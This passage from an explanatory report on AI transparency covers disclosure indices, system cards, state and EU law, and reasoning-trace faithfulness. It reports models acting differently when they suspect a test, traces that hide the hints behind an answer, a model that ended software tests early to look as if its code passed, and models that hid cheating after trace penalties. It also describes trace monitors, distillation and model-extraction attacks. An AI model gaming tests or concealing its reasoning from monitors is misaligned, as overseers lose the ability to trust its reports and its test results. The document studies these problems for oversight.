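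Even the smaller fall is partly due to changes in the questions. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones, and 9 were unchanged. Several had become stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague list of abilities such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Companies also cooperated less in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted that year agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. This lowers scores because companies can disclose information in their own reports that researchers can't find elsewhere. Companies' reports averaged 54 points and researchers' reports averaged 25, although companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

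The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from companies that answered a question in 2024 and gave less information in 2025:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Nothing about the size |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied the computing power | Nothing about the supplier |
| Meta | 16,000 chips of a named type | The type of chip and 7.38 million hours of chip time, but not the number of chips |
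| Mistral | A model that anyone could download | A closed model |

Wan and colleagues count all four as regressions. Only Meta's answer is a doubtful case, because total chip time is more useful than the number of chips alone for estimating how much computing a training run took.

Clearer evidence of Meta's decline is that it published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google published documents for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. IBM gained 31 points, however, and Writer gained 16. Disclosure therefore declined at some important companies, but the drop in the average greatly exaggerates the change.

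The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later, and several developers have since replaced the models it scored. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides some newer evidence on training data. It examined sixteen notable downloadable models and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model along with the data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a public project.

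### What a transparency score leaves out

The Index awards points for what companies disclose, and the researchers usually can't check whether it is true. A developer that publishes a risk test showing that its model gave harmful answers 1% of the time can earn the point even if the test was badly designed.

A true disclosure can also mislead. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on where it used the electricity. Under another accounting method, which credits Meta for buying clean energy, the figure was zero. A reader who sees only the zero might think the training had no effect on the climate.

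Developers can earn some points without disclosing the information requested. For example, a developer that rents computers may not know how much energy they used, so it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. This is reasonable because it shows outsiders whom to ask, but the energy figure is still missing. All points also count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for revealing how much computing power it used.

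The Index's scores also do not measure whether anyone acts on the information. In Bovens's terms, the Index is a weak forum, because its researchers question companies and publish a judgement but can impose nothing worse than bad publicity. Even so, some companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft because the researchers asked. The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from being near the top.

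### Reading a system card

A system card can include statements about both the model and the company. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described how it enforced its usage rules. Automated systems looked for misuse, human reviewers checked them, and repeat offenders could get a warning, a suspension or a ban. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the o3 card, where OpenAI wrote that the model can refuse to use its image tool if a request may break the rules. This describes the model's behaviour but doesn't reveal who at OpenAI reviews misuse or what they do about it.

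Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, contains statements of both kinds:

| Statement | What it accounts for or explains | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The training data came from the public internet up to July 2025, third parties, contractors, users who had agreed, and synthetic data | Anthropic's choice of data, in broad terms | Very little, because the categories don't identify particular sources |
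| Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of safeguards against theft and against misuse for weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic's decision about release | Whether the decision fits Anthropic's published policy, but not the confidential evidence for it |
| The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety testing group, also tested the model | Who did the testing | Whether these organisations confirm it |
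| The model voiced a suspicion that it was in a test in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits | How the model behaves | Whether similar tests on the public model give a similar result |
| Suppressing internal patterns linked to this suspicion increased misbehaviour in some tests | Part of the reason for the model's good behaviour | Almost nothing without access to the model's internals |

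None of these statements would explain a particular answer to a user. The last two explain the model's general tendencies, which matter more to a regulator deciding whether the tests are reliable.

### Interpretability as safety evidence

The experiment in the last row of the table used interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, to address a serious weakness in safety tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass every test and still misbehave in ordinary use.

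A neural network processes text as long lists of numbers. Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were associated with the model recognising that a situation was artificial. They then suppressed some of the patterns while the model ran and repeated the safety tests. The model misbehaved more in some tests, which suggests that its good results had depended partly on recognising that the tests were artificial. This finding is more credible than most of what a developer publishes about itself because it was unfavourable to Anthropic.

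Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 tests normally and in 6 of 100 when researchers suppress a pattern they have labelled "this is a test". This result is hard to interpret without further information, because suppressing any pattern can disrupt a model. The researchers should therefore also suppress unrelated patterns equally strongly. If misbehaviour then rises to 5 in 100, general disruption explains most of the effect. If it stays at 1 in 100, the model's suspicion that it was being tested probably mattered. The label is also an interpretation, since the same pattern might respond to fiction as well as to tests.

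Outsiders can test Claude's behaviour through Anthropic's public service, but they can't repeat this experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Trying the method on a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, could show that it works in general, but not that Anthropic applied it properly to Claude. To check that, an auditor would need access to Claude itself, the patterns Anthropic chose, how strongly it suppressed them, and the complete results.

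DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can study its internals, but they won't learn who chose its training data or decided that it was ready for release. DeepSeek scored only 32 points.

### Developers' reasons for withholding information

Anthropic gave the Index the same reason for 27 of the 100 questions, that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 33 questions. Google did so for 30, and sometimes gave more specific reasons:

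- Details of the training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it.
- Figures on computing power, combined with other facts about the model, could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer it.
- The industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects.
- The cost of building a model is highly confidential.

These reasons justify some secrecy, but less than Google practises. An attacker could use a list of websites that Google collects text from, but would gain little from the total size of the data. Environmental figures are hard to compare because there is no standard method for calculating them, but Google could publish its figures and explain how it arrived at them.

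Security is a weaker reason for withholding information than developers sometimes suggest. Eight of the 13 companies described in general terms how they protect their models from theft. These include Google and Anthropic, which cite security when they refuse to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail poses little or no security risk.

Lawsuits are another likely reason for secrecy about data. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its sources may give future claimants evidence. That risk does little to justify the secrecy, because the purpose of accountability disclosure is to make developers answer for their choices.

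The competition argument is stronger. IBM disclosed its computing power and costs, including about 10 million dollars for one small Granite model. But IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much without more harm to their business.

### Legal duties in the United States and the EU

Laws now determine some of what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The EU's AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

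| | California's SB 53, for large developers | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | A summary of the training data |
| What authorities get | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company | Technical documentation on request, including the amount of computing power, and reports of serious incidents for models with systemic risk |
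| What companies that build on the model get | Only what the public gets | Documentation of what the model can and can't do |
| Protection for secrets | Developers may redact what they publish | Authorities must keep trade secrets confidential |
| Highest fine | 1 million dollars per violation | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore at least see that information is missing, and the state's attorney general could later compare the two versions.

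The law also partly addresses whether developers' statements are true, which the Index does not check. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they are often the only people who know that a published statement is false.

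New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could matter more than another published framework, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises.

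The EU's AI Act requires these developers to give more information to the authorities than to the public. Wan and colleagues note that it requires little public disclosure, although they expected its compulsory summary of training data to improve future Index scores. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which encourages them to consider publishing some of the documents they prepare for regulators. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, helped write the code. The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and fines became possible a year later.

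### What redaction looks like in practice

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR had much deeper access than the public, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could state when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

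METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the central question. This is better than trusting Anthropic's alone, because METR doesn't sell the model and readers know how much is missing. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check whether one would.

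Outside reviewers with deep access to a company can uncover problems that no published document would reveal. In 2026, reviewers with such access to OpenAI found gaps in its internal monitoring. Anthropic plans to go further and place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and expects them to verify safety practices and report incidents.

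### Secret figures on computing power

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train its models. Most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some among the most capable in the world. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the announcement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would weaken the company's competitive position somewhat, but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

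The mistake affects the law directly. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently fall below it. Anthropic must still publish its safety framework if it has trained any model above the threshold, but the law doesn't require release reports for models below it. McCandlish warned that the threshold can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 with the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, which the EU already uses.

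Wrong estimates of computing power also distort forecasts. Suppose a new model performs as well as if its developer had used last year's methods with 10 times the computing power. Outsiders believe that computing power rose fivefold, so they conclude that better methods contributed a factor of 2, because 5 × 2 = 10. If computing power only doubled, better methods contributed a factor of 5. Policymakers who relied on the first estimate would expect a limit on computing power to slow progress much more than it would.

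Some proposals for international agreements depend on such limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses one called Plan A, which would let developers publish better methods on the assumption that governments could monitor every group of computers large enough to exploit them. If capable models need less computing power than people thought, smaller, unmonitored groups of computers could become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing only "most" of its models, so its largest ones may have used more computing power.

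The disclosure, as reported, was also limited because Anthropic gave an upper bound for most of its models, not a figure for each one. McCandlish argued that a lower legal threshold might affect Anthropic more than its rivals because it trains models more efficiently, but acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures. Outsiders can't test his claim while the other developers keep their figures secret.

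In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures showing how well successive OpenAI models predicted text after the first stage of training. He suggested that developers could use this measure to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He noted that developers rarely share such data and warned that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

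A company can end voluntary exchanges of this kind whenever it decides that they cost too much. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has instead proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Designing disclosure for its audience

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaign groups, thinks developers should start by asking who will use the information they publish. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make this argument in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for the organisation, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Both have spent decades working on company reporting about issues such as climate change and human rights.

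Readers of AI developers' disclosures have different decisions to make. Investors need to know about risks to a company's finances, governments need to know about its effects on society, and researchers may want test results that would mean little to either. One document can't serve all of them well. Tiered disclosure suits a welfare office for similar reasons.

Allison-Hope and Wallace also borrow the idea of material information from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. By this test, a company should explain who in its management and on its board is ultimately responsible for risk, which is often more useful than a long list of safety programmes. It should also publish on a regular schedule and use the same methods each year, so that readers can compare companies and notice changes,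 such as when AI21 Labs quietly stopped reporting the size of its training data.

The approach works less well if the developer decides what each audience needs. Busuioc and colleagues' complaint about the logic of communication would then apply, since the company could call an awkward fact immaterial and leave it out. Almost any customer would have considered the computing power used to train Claude immaterial, but California's legislators used computing power to decide which models their law would cover. A regulator or standards body should therefore decide what each report must contain, after asking the people who will rely on it.

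## Reasoning traces shown, summarised or withheld

Developers also decide how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. In a trace, the model may restate the question, try an approach, find a mistake and start again, in ordinary language. The trace looks like an explanation of the model's answer, which a neural network otherwise can't provide.

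In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first model of this kind, and chose not to show users the raw traces. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company wanted to be able to monitor traces, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train it to make its traces follow company policy or please users, and it did not want users to read traces that lacked this training. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage, but did not state how much each reason counted.

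OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer and showed users a model-written summary.

### What developers show in late 2026

A developer can show the whole reasoning trace, a summary of it, or nothing. The table gives the settings for software companies that build products on the models. These companies then choose what their own customers see.

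| Developer | Readable text sent by default | The most a software company can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | The answer | The answer and a summary |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | The answer | The answer and a summary |
| Google (Gemini) | The answer, with a summary in some settings | The answer and a summary |
| DeepSeek (V4, in its thinking mode) | The answer and the full trace | The answer and the full trace |

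Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that no setting returns the raw trace. A different model from the one the customer is using summarises it. OpenAI's equivalent guide also describes optional summaries, which some customers can use only after verifying their organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which uses Gemini 3.6 Flash as its example, describes summaries of the raw text too, but warns that they may be empty, for instance when the model did little reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains how to read the full trace, which is returned alongside the answer.

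According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI hides the reasoning traces of the models it runs itself, but not those of gpt-oss. Anyone can download gpt-oss, and a developer can hardly hide the output of a model running on someone else's computer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge for the whole reasoning trace, which at OpenAI can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic warns customers that the billed token count won't match the text they receive, so they can't check the bill by counting tokens. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may not help, because Anthropic's newer models might refuse.

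### Whether a trace is an explanation

A reasoning trace, unlike a post-hoc explanation, comes before the answer and helps to produce it. But the model also does a great deal of calculation that never appears as text, and it can rely on something the trace doesn't mention.

Researchers can test this by cutting the trace short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered part probably did not determine it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind on Claude models, in which the answer depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes later research in which models often settled on an answer early and kept writing. The last part of such a trace looks like deliberation to a reader but does not affect the answer.

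Even a perfect trace would not account for the developer's decisions, but it might contain instructions from the company that uses the model. If an airline has instructed its chatbot to bring up refunds only when customers ask, the model may write in its trace that it shouldn't mention them. A customer who read the trace would learn about the airline's decision, which she couldn't learn from the answer.

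### Anthropic's faithfulness test

A trace is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions:

1. They gave the model a question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the same question again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer.
3. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had presumably caused the change.
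4. They checked whether the trace admitted using the hint.

faithfulness rate = cases in which the trace admits using the hint ÷ cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer

Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day: Earth, Jupiter, Mars or Saturn. The correct answer is Jupiter. The hint is a note that an astronomy professor believes the answer is Saturn.

| | Answer | Trace |
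|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Jupiter | Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours, and Saturn takes a little longer. |
| With the hint, faithful trace | Saturn | I would have picked Jupiter, but the professor thinks it's Saturn and probably knows better. |
| With the hint, unfaithful trace | Saturn | Both planets spin fast. Saturn is more flattened at the poles, which suggests that it spins faster. |

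Saturn really is more flattened, but that is because it is less dense. A reader who doesn't know this would take the last trace for an astronomical argument and wouldn't realise that the professor's opinion had affected the answer. She could find out by asking again without the hint, which would give her the counterfactual explanation that the model would have answered Jupiter without the professor's opinion.

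The same thing could happen outside a test. A woman tells a chatbot that her accountant thinks she can deduct the cost of her home office, and the chatbot gives a legal argument for deducting it. She takes this as a second opinion, though the chatbot may only have repeated her accountant's opinion with better reasons.

Young's *Lie to Me* reports that in Anthropic's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces disclosed its use of the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long and thorough trace is not evidence of faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit the hints for a higher score, their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

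### Newer results from 2026

In March 2026 Young published a similar test of 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

Young measured admissions in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint. In the other, software searched the trace for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and three other models voted on the unclear cases.

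| Model | Admitted, with Claude as judge | Admitted, by phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
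| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| All cases | 70% | 83% |

One measure used Claude to check traces for reliance on the hint, while the other used a phrase search that accepted any mention of it. A trace that mentions the professor but presents Saturn as an independently derived answer would pass the phrase search and fail Claude's check. The two measures gave 97% and 54% for hints from a professor, and Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one measure and first by the other. Disagreement between attribution methods causes the same kind of problem.

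DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 75% doesn't show that traces have become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

How often traces mentioned a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. With Claude as judge, traces mentioned using a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but mentioned following an answer the model had supposedly given earlier only 36% of the time. Another study that Young cites found that DeepSeek-R1's traces mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Traces may therefore be better at revealing misconduct than at revealing everyday influences such as the accountant's opinion, although the result on exploiting hints for a higher score suggests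 the opposite.

Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Suppose the hint caused only 90 of 100 switches, and the model acknowledged the hint in 63 of those 90. The published rate would be 63%, but the true rate would be 70%. Young used settings that make a model's answers vary less, which should keep this error small.

Outsiders can test a model's reasoning trace for omissions only if they can read the trace itself. With GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, they would be reading a summary, and anything missing from it could have been absent from the trace or lost in summarising.

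### Traces as warnings

*Lie to Me* treats an unmentioned hint as a failure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look for arguments for Saturn, and the model might then choose Saturn because of the argument about flattened poles. A trace that left out the professor's opinion would be incomplete, but the model wouldn't have made up its reasons afterwards.

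An incomplete trace can still be useful to someone looking for problems. METR, the evaluation group that examined Anthropic's research, has argued that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful, and Young's second study supports this. It counted hint-related words in the traces and answers separately, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
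|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find a sign of the hint in about 33% of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the traces. The difference was especially large for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers but in 93% of its traces.

These figures probably make the traces look somewhat better than they are. The word list included "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear in ordinary reasoning, and a trace is usually much longer than an answer, so it has more chances of a false match. But the gap is so large that false matches are unlikely to explain most of it.

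OpenAI found a similar benefit in 2025 with a model that sometimes ended software tests early to make it look as if its code had passed. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its traces caught 95%. Perhaps reading the traces helped so much because cheating on a programming task takes planning, which the model does in its trace, while following a professor's hint doesn't.

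A trace is less useful to the woman with the home office, who wants to know why the chatbot agreed with her accountant. Traces that often reveal cheating may still not mention the accountant.

### Training rival models on traces

Showing traces also has a disadvantage for the developer, because rivals can use them for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. For example, a model learns very little from being told only that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A trace might show that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing. A model trained on these steps can learn a method that works for any pair of numbers.

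A 2025 copy of DeepSeek's earlier documentation told customers that they could "view, display, and distill" traces from deepseek-reasoner, the name of its reasoning model at the time. American developers object to distillation for safety as well as business reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls traces a prime target and warns that a distilled model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

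OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, reported that an organised attempt to extract hidden reasoning had begun by early July. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* defended the protection of exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company's evidence was an experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which models that learned from exact traces did better than models that learned from high-level summaries. OpenAI also reported that, in an internal test, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

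Summaries are a sensible compromise if exact traces are much more valuable to a copier. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that premise. It found that simple attacks using data easily available from commercial models improved a copy's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. After distillation, the copies went through further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's experiment included only a light version of this step, so both findings can be true, and the value of hiding traces depends on how much further training a copier can do.

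A summary may still reveal all of the reasoning on an easy problem. In Anthropic's guide, the sample summary for a calculation involving 1071 and 462 contains every step.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the developer shows the trace but slightly changes how the model chooses its words, making the text much less useful for training a copy. Users could still read the reasoning, but anyone using the trace as evidence would need to know that the developer had altered it for its own purposes.

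O'Shei objects that customers pay for the traces and need them when a model carries out long tasks on its own, because the trace often shows the first sign that something is going wrong. The objection is strong for a company whose model can delete files or send payments. Anthropic has begun testing short progress updates between steps, which may partly meet this need.

The safety argument for withholding full reasoning traces is strongest for dangerous skills such as attacking computer systems. It hardly applies to a question about an airline refund, where the remaining reasons for secrecy are mostly commercial. A developer could show full traces for ordinary subjects and summaries for dangerous ones, though the full traces would give rivals some useful training material.

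### Pressure to make traces look acceptable

Showing traces could also make them less faithful to the model's reasoning. A rude or alarming trace can embarrass a company as much as a bad answer can, so the company has a reason to train the model to write nicer ones. OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2024.

There is evidence that penalising models for what they write in their reasoning traces does harm. Naru News reports that when OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its traces, it cheated less, but it still cheated and no longer wrote about it.

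A hypothetical example shows why this is a bad trade-off. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and its reasoning traces reveal 90 of those cases. After the training, it cheats on 60 tasks and its traces reveal none. The model cheats less often, but the number of unnoticed cases has risen from 10 to 60.

Some training of traces is hard to avoid. Young notes that the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model whose rewards did not depend on how its traces read, mixed languages and were hard to follow. A developer that wants people to understand the traces has to influence how the model writes them. Training for readable language is probably less harmful than training for acceptable content, but both reward the model for writing something different from what it otherwise would have.

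When another model summarises the reasoning trace, developers are under less pressure to make the trace itself polite, because they can adjust the summary instead. At Anthropic, the model that does the reasoning never receives the summary.

This is a good reason to keep raw traces from the general public, but not from auditors, who are unlikely to be put off by ugly ones. Hiding traces also makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a developer has cleaned them up. Developers should therefore state in their system cards whether they rewarded or penalised what their models wrote in traces. Rivals would learn little from this disclosure, and readers need it to judge how far to trust a clean trace.

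### Responsibility for an error in the summary

When a developer provides only a summary, what people can check depends on their access:

| Who | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | The answer, and the summary if the software company displays it | Whether the two fit together |
| Auditor with ordinary access | The same, for as many questions as she can pay for | Whether the answer changes when she adds or removes a hint |
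| Auditor with the developer's permission | The raw traces as well, and the instructions for the model that writes the summaries | Whether a summary left something out or changed it |
| Developer | Everything, including how it trained both models | All of this, whenever it wants |

Suppose the woman with the home office used a tax assistant that a software company built on Claude. The trace reads, "The rule is unclear, but her accountant thinks it's deductible, so I'll agree." The summary reads, "Checked the rules on home offices and concluded that the cost is deductible." She claims the deduction, and the tax office rejects it and fines her.

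By the reasoning in the Air Canada case, the software company would probably be liable to her for its product's output. But the company never saw the trace, so it can't tell whether the summary was wrong or the accountant never appeared in the trace. Anthropic could find out, but she has no contract with Anthropic. A 2026 forum post, *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, warns programmers to keep this in mind before promising anyone an audit trail.

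Anthropic's system leaves a possible way to settle such a dispute. With each answer, the software company receives an encrypted copy of the full trace, which only Anthropic can read. If the software company kept this copy and Anthropic still had the key, a court could order Anthropic to decrypt it. The court could then compare the summary with the full trace, but it still couldn't be sure that the trace faithfully reflected the model's reasoning.

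A developer could also measure the errors in advance by extending the hint test to summaries. Suppose a model follows a hint in 1,000 cases, and the hint appears in the trace in 700 of them and in both the trace and the summary in 500. The model failed to mention the hint 300 times, and the summary dropped it another 200 times. An auditor with access to the traces could repeat the count on a sample. Only the developer can reduce the number of hints dropped from summaries, so it should be responsible for those 200 cases. A software company that knew both figures could decide whether the summaries were good enough to show to people asking about their taxes.

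## What explanations reveal to attackers

Developers hide their models' reasoning traces partly to stop rivals from using the traces to train copies (distillation). Explanations of simpler models, such as credit-scoring models, raise a similar problem, because an explanation that helps a customer understand a model may also help someone copy it or find out whose data was used to train it. How much it helps depends on the kind of explanation.

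### Copying a linear model

Suppose a lender offers its credit model as an online service, so that anyone can enter an applicant's details and get a score. The model is linear and has 1,000 inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

A linear model scores an applicant by multiplying each of 1,000 facts about them by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant, b. To copy the model, a rival has to find the 1,000 weights and b. If it enters zero for every input, the score is b. If it then changes only the first input to 1, the score is w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives the first weight, w₁. It can find the other 999 weights the same way, so it has the whole model after 1,001 queries.

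Now suppose the service explains each score by giving its gradient, which is how much the score would change for a small increase in each input. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one query reveals all 1,000 of them. The rival can then work out b by subtracting the weighted inputs from the score.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that copying a model from its outputs alone works in practice. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that hosted models for customers, then copied them through the public interface. Copying one Amazon model took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. The services made copying easier by returning precise confidence scores. When only the decision was returned, some models took up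 to 100 times as many queries to copy, but copying was still possible.

Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so the 1,001 queries cost about 50 cents. Hiding the gradients would therefore hardly protect a linear model that anyone can query. Hiding them matters more for larger models, which can take millions of queries to copy.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured how much gradients help an attacker copy an image recognition model. Their copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, which some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, gave practically no protection.

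### What one counterfactual can reveal

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual can be enough to reconstruct how a linear model separates people it accepts from people it refuses, even though a counterfactual tells a refused applicant about only one other set of inputs. Whether one is enough depends on how the lender decides which change is the smallest.

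Take the lender that calculates income − 2 × debts and requires a score of 28. It refused a woman with an income of 30,000 euros and 6 debts. Two ways of measuring the smallest change give her different advice:

| How the lender measures the change | Nearest applicant it would accept | Change in income (thousands) and debts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, as on a map | Income 32, debts 2 | +2 and −4 |
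| Sum of the separate changes | Income 30, debts 1 | 0 and −5 |

When distance is measured in a straight line, the changes are proportional to the weights. Here the changes are +2 and −4, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2, and putting the new values into the formula gives the pass mark, 32 − 4 = 28. When distance is measured as the sum of the changes, a reader learns that one debt counts for more than 1,000 euros of income, but not how much more. For a model with 1,000 inputs, Otto and colleagues' bound for this type of measure is 1,001 counterfactuals.

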